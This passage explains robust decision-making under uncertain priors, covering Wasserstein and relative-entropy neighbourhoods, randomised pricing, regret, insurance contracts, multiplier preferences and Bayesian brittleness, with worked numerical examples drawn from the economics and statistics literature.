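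Suppose the reference prior is the point mass at 10 and the target is 9 dollars. The best fixed price is 9, with k = 9. Drawing the price from a density proportional to 1/p between 8.07 and 10 also meets the target and reduces k to about 4.66. This random policy is also the maxmin policy for a radius of 0.20. The paper proves that targets and radii lead to the same family of random prices, and gives the condition under which a particular target and radius select the same policy.

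The two approaches can still perform differently in practice, because sellers may choose targets and radii that do not correspond. In the paper's simulations, the target-based policy earned more when the true valuations were mostly low or the radius was small, while the maxmin policy did better in other cases.

### A seller who wants to limit regret

Ball and Kattwinkel apply their procedure to the earlier seller, who knows only the range of possible valuations and wants to limit regret. In units of ten dollars, the range of 5 to 10 dollars is 0.5 to 1. The original policy charges 0.5 with probability 0.307, and its regret jumps from 0.347 to almost 0.5 when the valuation falls just below the range. Its worst expected regret over a Wasserstein neighbourhood of any positive radius is therefore at least 0.5.

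The new policy keeps the density 1/p between 0.5 and 1. It spreads the remaining probability between a lowest price κ and 0.5, with density α/p. These prices must have a total probability of 0.307, so

α ln(0.5/κ) = 0.307.

A buyer's average payment now rises by α for each unit of valuation between κ and 0.5, and by 1 for each unit between 0.5 and 1. Regret, the valuation minus the payment, is therefore constant from 0.5 to 1, where it equals

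R₀ = 0.5 − α(0.5 − κ).

Below 0.5, regret rises by α − 1 for each unit the valuation falls, until the valuation reaches κ.

The radius determines κ. Nature's best prior gives probability κ/p to valuations of at least p, for every p between κ and 1, so all prices in this range earn κ. The distance of this prior from the original set is the average amount by which valuations fall short of 0.5. Setting this distance equal to r gives

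κ(1 + ln(0.5/κ)) = 0.5 − r,

which has the same form as the equation for the lowest random price around a valuation of 10. Each unit of Nature's budget adds α − 1 to expected regret, so the worst expected regret is

R₀ + (α − 1)r.

(The formula printed in Ball and Kattwinkel's proposition has the value of α for a radius of 1 in the last term, apparently a misprint. Their proof gives the version above, with α for radius r.)

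| Radius | Lowest price | α | Regret from 0.5 to 1 | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | point mass | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 0.001 | 0.469 | 4.75 | 0.351 | 0.355 |
| 0.003 | 0.446 | 2.70 | 0.355 | 0.360 |
| 0.0053 | 0.429 | 2 | 0.358 | 0.363 |
| 0.01 | 0.429 | 2 | 0.358 | 0.368 |

The policy stops changing at a radius of about 0.0053, where α reaches 2. From that radius on, lowering a valuation below 0.5 adds no more regret than raising one above 1 by the same amount. Spreading prices further down would not help, because Nature could use its whole budget to raise valuations above 1. No policy can prevent this, since the average payment eventually grows more slowly than the valuation, and regret then rises almost one for one with the valuation. The worst expected regret beyond this radius is therefore 0.358 + r.

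Making the decision robust raises regret by at most 0.011 for valuations within the original range, but lowers it from almost 0.5 to about 0.358 for a valuation just below 0.5.

Simply widening the range of valuations would not have worked. If the seller allowed for valuations from 0.429 to 1 and solved the original problem again, the best policy would charge exactly 0.429 with probability 0.153, so regret would jump at valuations just below 0.429.

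If the lowest valuation is at most 1/e, or about 0.368, the original policy has no point mass. It remains optimal for every radius r, and its worst expected regret is 1/e + r.

### When are random prices useful?

With a Wasserstein neighbourhood, random prices raise the revenue guarantee because the worst prior depends on the price.

A Prokhorov neighbourhood has one prior that is worst for every price. In the neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around a valuation of 10, it puts probability 0.9 on 9.90 and 0.1 on 0. Because this prior does not depend on the price, the seller gains nothing by randomising. Bergemann and Schlag show that the maxmin policy is a single price for their Prokhorov neighbourhoods in general. Auster (2018) explains this result in the same way in *Robust contracting under common value uncertainty*. In that explanation, if the seller is unsure only whether the buyer will accept,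 the worst prior is always the one that makes rejection most likely, so the problem reduces to one with a single, pessimistic prior.

Bergemann and Schlag find that a seller who wants to limit regret should always choose the price at random. A low price forgoes revenue from buyers who would have paid more, and a high price loses sales, so no single prior is worst for every price. Here too, they find that prices are lower than they would be without uncertainty.

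### Mixing in the worst case

Auster studies a buyer who makes an offer to the owner of a good. Only the owner knows its quality, which affects its value to both of them. The buyer has a reference prior F but is not fully confident in it. The buyer evaluates a contract by

(1 − ε) × (expected payoff under F) + ε × (worst payoff in any state).

This is the maxmin rule for the set of all mixtures (1 − ε)F + εG, where G can be any prior. Statisticians call this set an ε-contamination set. It allows for gross errors, since a share ε of the probability can move anywhere, but the rest must stay where F puts it. When F is a point mass, the set is the same as the total variation ball of radius ε around F.

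Suppose a low-quality good is worth 2 to the owner and 4 to the buyer, and a high-quality good is worth 6 to the owner and 10 to the buyer. If the buyer offers 6, she gains 4 if quality is high and loses 2 if it is low. If she offers 2, she gains 2 if quality is low and nothing if it is high. A buyer with a single prior should therefore offer 6 if the probability of high quality is at least one half, and 2 otherwise.

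If the buyer's ambiguity set contains probabilities of high quality both above and below one half, the best contract is a menu. The owner can sell for certain at a price of 3, or sell with probability 1/4 at a price of 6. An owner with a low-quality good gains 1 from either option and chooses the first. An owner with a high-quality good would lose from the first option and breaks even on the second, so chooses the second. The buyer's expected gain is then 1 for either quality, so it does not depend on the probability of high quality.

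With a continuum of qualities, Auster finds that the buyer still offers a single price when ε is small. When ε is large, the buyer offers a menu that has a different option for each quality and gives the buyer the same payoff from all of them. When ε is intermediate, owners of low-quality goods sell at a common price, while the menu separates the others.

These contracts have robust guarantees if F has a density, even though contamination sets are generally not globally robust. This is because the payoff can jump only at countably many qualities, which have probability zero under F, and the guarantee is already calculated with the worst possible payoff on the contaminated share.

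### Discounts for a model that is slightly wrong

A seller can also solve the original model and then lower the prices, without solving a new maxmin problem. Madarász and Prat (2017) recommend this in *Sellers with Misspecified Models* when the seller offers a menu of products but has only an approximate model of buyers' preferences.

Suppose a basic product yields a profit of 2 dollars and a deluxe product yields 10. In the model, the buyer is indifferent between them and chooses the deluxe product. If the real buyer values the deluxe product a cent less, he buys the basic one and the seller loses 8 dollars of profit. Lowering every price by a tenth of the product's profit makes the deluxe product 1 dollar cheaper and the basic product 20 cents cheaper. The buyer now prefers the deluxe product by 80 cents, so a small error no longer changes his choice, and the seller still earns 9 dollars.

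More generally, suppose the seller discounts each product by a share τ of its profit, and the model's estimate of the buyer's preference between any two products is off by at most e. The buyer will switch to a product with y dollars less profit only if τy ≤ e, so switching costs the seller at most e/τ. A larger τ reduces this loss but increases the discounts. If τ is proportional to √e, both losses shrink to zero as e does.

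*Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, also proves a converse. The maximum loss of a scheme that starts from the model's optimal menu and changes only the prices can vanish only if the scheme shares profit in a similar way.

Hart and Nisan (2025), in *The Root of Revenue Continuity*, prove a related result for a seller of one or more goods that cost nothing to produce. In that case, sharing a fixed proportion of profit means discounting all prices by the same percentage. Let R be the revenue from a menu under the reference prior. If the seller discounts every price by a share η, expected revenue under any prior at Wasserstein distance W is at least

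(1 − η)(R − W/η).

The proof compares two buyers who face the original menu. One has valuations x, receives each good with the probabilities q and pays s. The other has valuations y/(1 − η), receives the goods with the probabilities q′ and pays s′. Each prefers their own choice to the other's, so

q·x − s ≥ q′·x − s′ and q′·y/(1 − η) − s′ ≥ q·y/(1 − η) − s.

Multiplying the second inequality by 1 − η and adding it to the first gives

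(q − q′)·(x − y) ≥ η(s − s′).

The probabilities for each good differ by at most 1, so the left side is at most the distance between x and y, summed over the goods. Hence s′ is at least s minus 1/η times this distance. A buyer with valuations y who faces the discounted menu makes the same choice as the second buyer and pays (1 − η)s′. Averaging over the best coupling of the two priors gives the bound.

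The best discount is η = √(W/R). If the seller believes that the valuation is 10 dollars and allows for a distance of 0.1, the discount is 10%. The price of 9 dollars and the guarantee of 8.10 dollars equal those of the best fixed price for the Wasserstein ball. The rule also applies to complicated menus for many goods, for which the maxmin solution may be difficult to find. Hart and Nisan point out that the rule works even if the seller fitted the original menu too closely to a sample of past valuations, as long as the sample is close to the true distribution.

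### Insurance against an uncertain loss

Kenneth Arrow showed that a risk-averse buyer should choose insurance with a deductible if the insurer is risk-neutral and both agree on the distribution of losses.

Birghila, Boonen and Ghossoub (2020), in *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility*, study an insurance buyer who is unsure of the loss distribution. In one example, the buyer considers all priors in a Wasserstein neighbourhood of the insurer's prior. The best contract still has a deductible. Under the worst prior, a loss above any given amount is at least as likely as under the insurer's prior.

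A Wasserstein neighbourhood can put probability on new states, so the buyer may also consider losses that the insurer thinks impossible. Birghila and colleagues find that when a risk-neutral insurer gives an event probability zero and the buyer does not, the best contract fully covers losses in that event. The insurer expects this cover to cost nothing, so the cover does not raise the premium.

Such a contract might tempt the buyer to exaggerate or conceal a loss. Birghila and colleagues therefore also study contracts in which neither the insurer's payment nor the buyer's remaining loss can fall as the total loss rises.

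In another of their examples, the buyer's neighbourhood uses the Rényi divergence, which generalises relative entropy. Enlarging this neighbourhood makes the buyer worse off by their own assessment but willing to pay more for insurance. *Distributionally Robust Insurance under Bregman-Wasserstein Divergence* (2026) describes growing interest in such problems and classifies the research by how it constructs the set of loss distributions.

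## When is relative entropy a better measure of distance between priors?

Relative entropy suits a decision-maker who accepts the reference prior's list of possible states but doubts their probabilities, while the Wasserstein distance suits one who suspects that the states themselves may be slightly wrong.

Suppose that under a seller's reference prior, a buyer values the good at 10 dollars with probability 0.7 and at 6 dollars with probability 0.3. A price of 10 dollars earns 7 on average, and a price of 6 earns 6. In a relative-entropy ball, Nature can only change the probabilities of these two valuations, while in a Wasserstein ball it can also lower valuations from 10 to 9.99.

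### Constraint and multiplier preferences

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted relative entropy from control theory, where engineers look for rules that still work if their model is somewhat wrong. They use it in two criteria. Constraint preferences apply the maxmin rule to a relative-entropy ball around the reference prior ν, so decision x has the value

inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] : R(μ‖ν) ≤ r }.

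Multiplier preferences replace the boundary with a penalty:

inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] + ξ R(μ‖ν) : μ any prior }, with ξ > 0.

QuantEcon's lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* takes the names of both criteria from a 2001 article by Hansen and Sargent. It describes both as expressing a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, in addition to the ordinary dislike of risk. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) applies the same idea to systems that change over time and relates it to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. In statistics, *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) scores an action by its expected loss under the worst prior in a relative-entropy ball.

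### Exponential tilting

The multiplier criterion has an explicit solution, which Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, derive one state at a time. Nature chooses the probabilities μ(θ), which must add up to 1. Setting the derivative of the penalised payoff to zero gives

u(x, θ) + ξ ln(μ(θ)/ν(θ)) + constant = 0,

so the worst prior is

μ*(θ) = ν(θ) exp(−u(x, θ)/ξ) / E_ν[exp(−u(x, θ)/ξ)].

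This is exponential tilting. Nature multiplies each probability by a factor that is larger when the payoff is lower, then rescales. Substituting μ* into the criterion gives the decision's score,

−ξ ln E_ν[exp(−u(x, θ)/ξ)].

For the seller who charges 10, the payoff is 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. With ξ = 10, the factors are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities by these factors gives 0.258 and 0.3, and dividing 0.258 by the sum of the two gives the valuation of 10 a probability of 0.462. The table shows the result for several values of ξ.

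| ξ | Probability of 10 under the worst prior | Expected revenue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.679 | 6.79 | 6.89 |
| 20 | 0.586 | 5.86 | 6.44 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 4.62 | 5.84 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 2.38 |

A large ξ heavily penalises Nature's changes to the prior, so the score for a price of 10 approaches its ordinary expected revenue of 7. As ξ tends to zero, that score tends to 0, the payoff in the worst state that has positive probability under the reference prior. A price of 6 sells in both states, so its score is 6 for every ξ. The seller therefore charges 10 when ξ is above about 11.5 and 6 when it is below.

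Constraint and multiplier preferences can lead to different decisions even when the worst prior is the same. Under multiplier preferences with ξ = 20, the worst prior for a price of 10 has a relative entropy of 0.029. A seller with constraint preferences and a radius of 0.029 has the same worst prior for that price, but values it at 5.86 and so charges 6. The seller with multiplier preferences adds the penalty, values it at 6.44, and charges 10.

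When ξ is large, the score is close to

E_ν[u] − Var_ν(u)/(2ξ),

so relative entropy penalises the variance of a decision's payoff under the reference prior. A Wasserstein neighbourhood instead penalises steepness, as the Lipschitz bound E_ν[u] − Lr shows. These can be very different. If a seller is certain that the valuation is 10 and charges 10, revenue has no variance under the prior, so relative entropy imposes no penalty at all. But revenue jumps at 10, and the Wasserstein guarantee is 0 for every positive radius.

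### Variational preferences

Both criteria are variational preferences, like the distance penalty in the previous section. The general form is

inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] + c(μ) : μ any prior },

where c is a convex penalty whose lowest value is 0. The maxmin rule sets c to 0 inside the ambiguity set and to infinity outside. Multiplier preferences set c to ξ times relative entropy.

The axioms that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave in 2006 weaken Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence. A preference between two options may now change when the person mixes both with a sure outcome, as long as the change depends on the proportion and not on which sure outcome it is. For example, the seller with ξ = 10 prefers a price of 6, with a score of 6, to a price of 10, with a score of 5.84. If the deal goes ahead only one time in ten, and the seller otherwise gets nothing, the scores are 0.60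 and 0.69, and the seller prefers the price of 10, because caution matters less when less is at stake. Under constraint preferences, both values would shrink to a tenth, so the preference would not change.

Hansen and Sargent point out that the 2006 axioms do not determine the penalty, just as the axioms of expected utility do not determine how much someone values money. The axioms therefore allow relative entropy but give no reason to prefer it to the Wasserstein distance. *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026) notes a similar freedom in econometrics, where researchers who worry about wrong models optimise different criteria and get substantively different procedures.

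### Several models, all possibly wrong

Hansen and Sargent distinguish ambiguity, which is not knowing how much weight to give each of several models, from misspecification, which is not knowing how a model's own probabilities are flawed. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci combine the two in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). The decision-maker has a set Q of models and penalises each prior by its divergence from the nearest one. With relative entropy, the criterion is

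inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] + ξ inf { R(μ‖q) : q in Q } : μ any prior }.

Hansen and Sargent study this special case in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022). The order of the two infima doesn't matter, so a decision's score is its lowest tilted score over the models in Q.

For example, suppose buyers value an item at either 10 or 6 dollars, and the probability of 10 is 0.7 in one model and 0.8 in another. A seller who applies the maxmin rule charges 10, which guarantees expected revenue of 7 dollars. With a penalty of ξ = 10, a price of 10 scores 7.05 under the second model but only 5.84 under the first. A price of 6 scores 6 under both, so the seller charges 6.

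The penalty forms a "protective belt" around the models, a phrase Ball and Kattwinkel quote. They say their own distance penalty has a similar motivation, but the belt excludes some priors that theirs allows. The divergences in this theory must be infinite when a prior gives positive probability to an event that the model excludes. So however large Q is, the belt contains no prior that gives positive probability to a valuation that every model in Q rules out.

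The strength of the penalty can vary. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2023), it depends on how well the agent's models explain past observations, so an agent whose models fit well worries less about misspecification. In the long run, the agent may behave like an expected-utility maximiser, a maxmin decision-maker or one with multiplier preferences, depending partly on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied.

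### Advantages of relative entropy

Relative entropy needs no ground metric, because it uses only the ratio of the two priors' probabilities in each state. Renaming the states, or replacing valuations with their logarithms, doesn't change it. This is an advantage when there are no natural distances between states. A doctor who is unsure which of five diseases a patient has can say how likely each one is, but might find it hard to say how far measles is from malaria. Total variation doesn't need a ground metric either, so this advantage is a reason to avoid the Wasserstein distance in such cases but not, by itself, a reason to choose relative entropy over total variation.

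Relative entropy also measures how quickly data can distinguish two priors. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, describe it as the expected log-likelihood ratio. If buyers' valuations are independent draws from μ, each observed valuation adds R(μ‖ν) on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of μ over ν. The worst prior for ξ = 10 in the table has a relative entropy of 0.12. Starting from even odds, it therefore takes about 24 observed buyers to bring the average log odds to the equivalent of 19 to 1. For ξ = 100, it takes about 2,700. A relative-entropy ball is thus a set of priors that a given amount of data could easily fail to rule out. *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment* uses relative entropy to define a "cloud" of models that are difficult to distinguish statistically from the decision-maker's original model.

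Relative entropy is also easy to compute with. The tilting formula applies to any payoff u for which exp(−u/ξ) has a finite average, even if the payoff jumps, and it doesn't require a search for the state to which Nature should move probability. Relative entropy can also give a finite worst-case loss where a Wasserstein ball of order 1 does not. Suppose a forecaster's error follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. The worst expected loss is infinite over a Wasserstein ball of order 1 with any positive radius. Over a relative-entropy ball of radius 0.1, it is about 1.77, which Nature achieves by raising the variance.

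In problems with several stages, relative entropy splits into parts. The divergence between two joint distributions of an unknown parameter and a future observation is the divergence for the parameter plus the average divergence for the observation given the parameter. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) uses such a decomposition to separate different aversions within one problem.

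Tilting also produces a prior that an analyst can examine. Under the conditions of a minimax theorem, the decision with the best score is an ordinary best reply to its worst prior, so the analyst can ask whether that prior is plausible. Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting it but warn against treating it as a belief, because it depends on the payoffs and the available decisions.

### The price of ignoring labels

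Relative entropy's independence from labels also makes it infinite between the point masses at 10 and 9.99. If we swap the labels 9.99 and 5,000 and leave 10 alone, a measure that ignores labels cannot change, so it must put the point mass at 10 as far from the one at 9.99 as from the one at 5,000. A measure that puts 9.99 closer to 10 must therefore depend on the labels.

This affects the price for the seller whose buyers value the good at 6 or 10. If only the weights on the two valuations change, the best price is always 6 or 10, because a price of 9, for example, reaches the same buyers as a price of 10 and earns less from each. But if both valuations are a cent lower than the seller thinks, a price of 10 earns nothing, and a price of 6 earns 4.20 instead of 6. Over a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the best fixed price is about 8.80, which guarantees 5.43.

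Economists who study the cost of information have met the same difficulty. They often measure the cost of learning something by how much it reduces entropy. In an example that Ball and Kattwinkel credit to the 2023 version of the paper by Pomatto and colleagues, learning whether a country's GDP is above or below the median costs exactly as much as learning whether the figure, in whole dollars, is odd or even. Both questions split the probability in half, and the reduction in entropy doesn't depend on which values are in which half.

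The alternative that Pomatto and colleagues propose takes distances into account. For states on a line, its cost of telling state i from state j is proportional to 1/(i − j)², so the cost is higher for closer states. Suppose GDP is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and a report indicates, correctly nine times out of ten, either whether GDP is above the median or whether it is even. The entropy reduction is 0.37 in both cases. Under the alternative, the report on parity costs about four times as much as the report on the median, because it requires telling every value from its neighbours.

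Suppose a seller's prior is that a buyer's valuation is equally likely to be any whole number of cents from 1 cent to 10 dollars. One change to this prior raises the probability of an odd number of cents from 0.5 to 0.6, and another raises the probability of a valuation above 5 dollars from 0.5 to 0.6. Both changed priors have a relative entropy of 0.02 with respect to the original, but the Wasserstein distance from the original is 0.1 cents for the first and 50 cents for the second. If the seller charges $5.01, average earnings are exactly the same after the first change and about 50 cents higher after the second, so the Wasserstein distance is a much better guide to which change matters for this seller.

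### How a defender of entropy can reply

One reply is that the GDP example concerns the wrong task. Pomatto and colleagues themselves distinguish the cost of producing information from the cost of processing it. In their illustration, a newspaper has to find out the facts, while its reader only has to take in what is printed. Once GDP is printed to the dollar, reading its last digit is no harder than comparing it with the median, so entropy suits the reader's problem. But a seller estimating what buyers would pay is more like the newspaper, because the seller has to find out the valuations.

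Another reply is that no one is certain of a valuation to the cent. If the reference prior is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 cents, lowering every valuation by a cent gives a relative entropy of only 0.0002. The relative entropy between the distributions of the seller's observations is the same if the valuation is certain but the seller observes it with a normal error of 50 cents. In both cases, a shift from 10 to 5, which is 500 cents, gives 50.

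This reply mostly works in practice. With a smooth reference prior, the guarantee of a posted price over a small relative-entropy ball is usually robust, and continuous payoffs didn't have the problem in the first place. But the reply brings back a judgement that relative entropy was supposed to avoid, because someone has to specify how wide the errors are. Like a ground metric, that width determines which valuations count as close. The reply also doesn't help a seller who uses past sales as the reference prior, because the ball then contains only reweightings of the valuations already in the data.

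Relative entropy is the better choice when the states have no meaningful distances, or when the decision-maker trusts the list of states and doubts only their frequencies. It can also be better when the reference prior is smooth and the main question is which models the data could have missed. Relative entropy leaves out the most important errors when nearby states are hard to tell apart and the payoff jumps between them.

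### Continuity axioms

The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler and those of Maccheroni and colleagues don't involve closeness between states, so they cannot rule out preferences that depend on the difference between 10 and 9.99. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ball and Kattwinkel add a topology on the states and ask which extra axioms correspond to robustness. They call a rule that assigns an outcome to each state an "act".

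Their first result concerns a single act f. Another act g is a graphical limit of f if, in each state, g gives an outcome that f gives in that state or in states arbitrarily close to it. For a closed ambiguity set and a utility that is continuous in the state, the guarantee of f is robust exactly when the decision-maker likes every graphical limit of f at least as much as f.

Suppose a seller knows only that the median valuation is 10 and charges 10. Under act f, buyers with valuations of at least 10 buy, while under act g only those with valuations above 10 do. The acts differ only at a valuation of exactly 10, where g gives no sale, as f does at every valuation below 10. This makes g a graphical limit of f. The seller strictly prefers f because it guarantees 5 dollars and g guarantees nothing, so the guarantee of f is not robust.

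The second result concerns the whole ambiguity set. It assumes that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state, and uses a stricter kind of limit, the Γ-limit. A Γ-limit of an act gives, in each state, the worst outcome that the act gives arbitrarily close by. The set is globally robust and also tight, meaning that some compact set of states has nearly all the probability under every prior in it, exactly when preferences satisfy three axioms:

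- The decision-maker likes a Γ-limit of an act at least as much as the act itself. Since the Γ-limit is never better in any state, this amounts to indifference.
- If the decision-maker likes some act h at least as much as every act in a bounded sequence, then h is also at least as good as a Γ-limit of the sequence.
- A strict preference between two acts survives if one replaces either of them with a fixed outcome outside some large enough compact set of states.

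A relative-entropy ball around a smooth prior violates the first axiom. The decision from an earlier section that yields 0 at valuations with finitely many decimals and 1 at all others has a guarantee of 1 over the ball. Its Γ-limit yields 0 everywhere, because valuations with finitely many decimals lie arbitrarily close to every valuation. A decision-maker with this ball therefore strictly prefers the original decision to its Γ-limit.

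Whether this preference is unreasonable depends on whether the person can really tell such valuations apart. The axioms take the topology as given, so they do not settle this. They do add a test based on choices, which someone can apply without knowing any of the theory of priors.

Stanca's *Robust Bayesian Choice* (2023) gives a related foundation for a decision-maker with a single prior. Robustness there means that the value of a decision problem varies continuously with the prior, and Stanca characterises it by stable choices when the available acts change slightly. Ball and Kattwinkel point out that this lets the decision-maker choose again after the prior changes, whereas their own test keeps the decision fixed.

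### Distances between whole sets of priors

A decision theory can also use a transport-type metric to compare ambiguity sets with each other. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of decisions and learning built on imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by sets of distributions. It is meant for cases where no hypothesis in the learner's prior is exactly true.

In its simplest form, the theory describes a set of priors by the function h that assigns to each bounded continuous payoff f its lowest average over the set. The distance between two sets is

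sup |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), sup |f|),

where f ranges over bounded Lipschitz functions. If each set contains a single prior, this is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein norm from an earlier section. For larger sets, it agrees up to a constant factor with the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any member of one set is from the other set.

For example, the set of all priors on valuations between 9 and 11 is at distance 0.01 from the set of all priors on valuations between 9 and 11.01. If f did not have to be Lipschitz, the formula would generalise total variation, and these two sets would be at the maximum distance from each other. The reason for preferring the weak topology is similar to the seller's. A learner whose hypotheses are all slightly wrong can still come close to the truth in the weak topology, even though every hypothesis may be at the maximum distance from the truth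 in total variation.

The theory also has versions of entropy and relative entropy, but uses the transport-type metric to measure convergence. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) similarly extends integral probability metrics to capacities, which give each event a number but need not add up as probabilities do. The paper gives conditions under which the extended version is a metric and induces a form of weak convergence.

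## Do nearby priors stay close after evidence arrives?

When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each state by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence in that state) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Two priors that are very close in Wasserstein distance can have posteriors that are far apart. The guarantee of a plan chosen in advance still holds, but this gap matters to anyone who reconsiders after seeing the evidence.

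### Twenty heads in a row

Let the state be a coin's chance of landing heads. One prior gives probability 1 to a chance of 0.5. A second prior gives probability 0.99 to 0.5 and probability 0.01 to 0.9. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004.

Now suppose the coin lands heads every time. The first prior never changes, because it allows for only one state. The second changes as follows:

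| Heads in a row | Probability of this result under the second prior | Posterior probability of a 0.9 chance | Distance between the posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.160 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.783 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.0012 | 0.999 | 0.400 |

Twenty heads in a row are about 127,000 times as likely from a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads as from a fair coin. Seeing them turns odds of 99 to 1 against the biased coin into nearly 1,300 to 1 in its favour.

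Bayes' rule works on ratios of probabilities, whereas the Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability moves and how far. If two priors' probabilities differ by at most a factor of c in every state, the posteriors' probabilities differ by at most a factor of c². *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) gives an example of this kind. A bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads on all ten tosses, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 0.910. Someone who thinks the bag holds 100 coins gets 0.912. But in the example with two priors, the ratio is infinite because the first prior gives the biased coin zero probability.

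The results that move the two posteriors far apart are rare under the second prior. Averaged over all possible results of twenty tosses, weighted by their probability under that prior, its posterior probability of a 0.9 chance is still exactly 0.01, so the average distance between the posteriors is still 0.004.

### A plan fixed before the tosses

Suppose someone who is certain that the coin is fair promises to bet 100 dollars on tails at even odds if twenty tosses all land heads. Under the first prior, the promise costs nothing on average. Under the second, the bet loses about 80 dollars on average once twenty heads have come up. But before the tosses, the second prior gives twenty heads a probability of only 0.0012, so the promise costs about 10 cents on average.

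A plan like this specifies an action for every possible result. Averaging over the results in each state turns the plan into an ordinary decision, whose payoff depends only on the state. All the earlier theorems about guarantees therefore apply to plans, including the one about neighbourhoods in weak, convex metrics.

With n tosses and payoffs between 0 and M, a plan's expected payoffs under two priors differ by at most nM times their Wasserstein distance, because two coins whose chances of heads differ by s can be tossed n times so that their results differ with probability at most ns. The bound weakens as n grows. With unlimited tosses, the long-run frequency reveals the chance of heads exactly, so the plan's payoff can jump between arbitrarily close chances of heads.

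The guarantee holds only for someone who sticks to the plan. A person who has seen twenty heads could instead update every prior in the neighbourhood and apply the maxmin rule again. If the second prior is in the neighbourhood, this person will refuse the bet on tails.

### Plans, posteriors and actions

The value of a plan, the posterior and the best action can each be stable when the others are not. For the seller who is certain of 10, the one-cent shift eliminates the revenue from a price of 10, but the best price and the revenue from it each fall by only a cent.

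The best action can also jump while its value barely changes. Suppose a buyer values an item at $10 with probability 0.6 and at $6 otherwise. Prices of $10 and $6 both earn $6 on average. If the probability rises to 0.61, the best price is $10, which earns $6.10, but if it falls to 0.59, the best price is $6, which still earns $6.

A large change in the posterior may not affect the action. For example, someone offered a free bet on heads should take it whether the chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.9.

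### Bayesian brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan prove that posteriors can be extremely unstable, a property they call brittleness. They consider a statistician who wants to estimate some feature of an unknown distribution, such as its mean, from independent draws. The statistician has a model, which specifies one distribution of the data for each value of a parameter θ, and a prior over θ. They allow each distribution in the model to be replaced with any other that is less than α away, in either total variation or the Prokhorov metric. The statistician observes each draw only to within a margin δ.

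The main assumption is that, as δ shrinks, the probability of landing within δ of any given value tends to zero, uniformly over values and over θ, so no distribution in the model concentrates probability on a point. Owhadi and colleagues note that most parametric models meet this condition. They show that for every α, however small, there is a margin below which, for any number of draws and any data, Nature can push the posterior estimate as low or as high as the original prior allows the feature to be.

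A weak, convex metric does not prevent this. If we treat each distribution of the data as a state, Nature moves every state by less than α. Nature's options therefore lie within an infinite-order Wasserstein ball of radius α, which is contained in the order-1 ball of the same radius. With the Prokhorov metric as the ground metric, the order-1 distance is weak and convex, yet its ball contains all the harmful priors.

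The proof works by making the observed data improbable under almost every value of θ. In the paper's illustration, the data lie between 0 and 1, the prior over θ is uniform, and the statistician wants to estimate the mean. The data tend to be near 0 when θ is near 0 and near 1 when θ is near 1. The statistician observes a single draw of 1/2, which favours neither end, so the posterior estimate is 1/2.

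Now suppose that, for every θ below 0.999, we multiply the density in a small interval around 1/2 by a billionth and rescale the rest slightly. Each distribution changes very little in total variation, because the interval is narrow. But if the margin of observation fits inside the interval, the draw of 1/2 is far more probable when θ is at least 0.999. These values of θ had a prior probability of 0.001 and now have a posterior probability of over 0.999, so the estimate is close to 1. A similar change for all θ above 0.001 would make the estimate close to 0.

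A second theorem covers sets of priors that fix only finitely many features of the unknown distribution, such as its first k moments. In one version, the estimate of the mean before any data is at most 1/2. After one draw, observed to within δ, the highest possible estimate is at least

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

With one moment and a margin of one millionth, the bound is about 0.90. With ten moments, it reaches 0.90 only if the margin is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which no instrument could achieve. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed margin, these brittleness results disappear when the number of moments is large enough.

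### Is the worst prior a fair test?

One objection is that the gap is placed after the data are known. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors in Bayesian sensitivity analysis always depend on the data. Statisticians already knew of a milder form of the effect, called dilation, in which evidence widens the range of answers over a set of priors.

The reply is fair if the question is how wrong a posterior could be once the data are in. It is weaker if a plan is fixed in advance, because the worst case must then be a single prior for all possible data. A gap around 1/2 does harm only if a draw lands in it, which is very unlikely under the altered model.

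Another objection is that the altered models are unrealistic because they make the observed data so improbable. Owhadi and colleagues therefore limit how much the probability of the data can vary. They let every distribution in the model give the data a probability within a factor a of a common benchmark. The statistician wants to estimate the probability that a draw exceeds 3/4, knowing only that the mean is 3/8 on average under the prior. Before the data, the highest possible estimate is 1/2. Afterwards, as the margin of observation shrinks, it approaches

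1/(1 + 1/a²).

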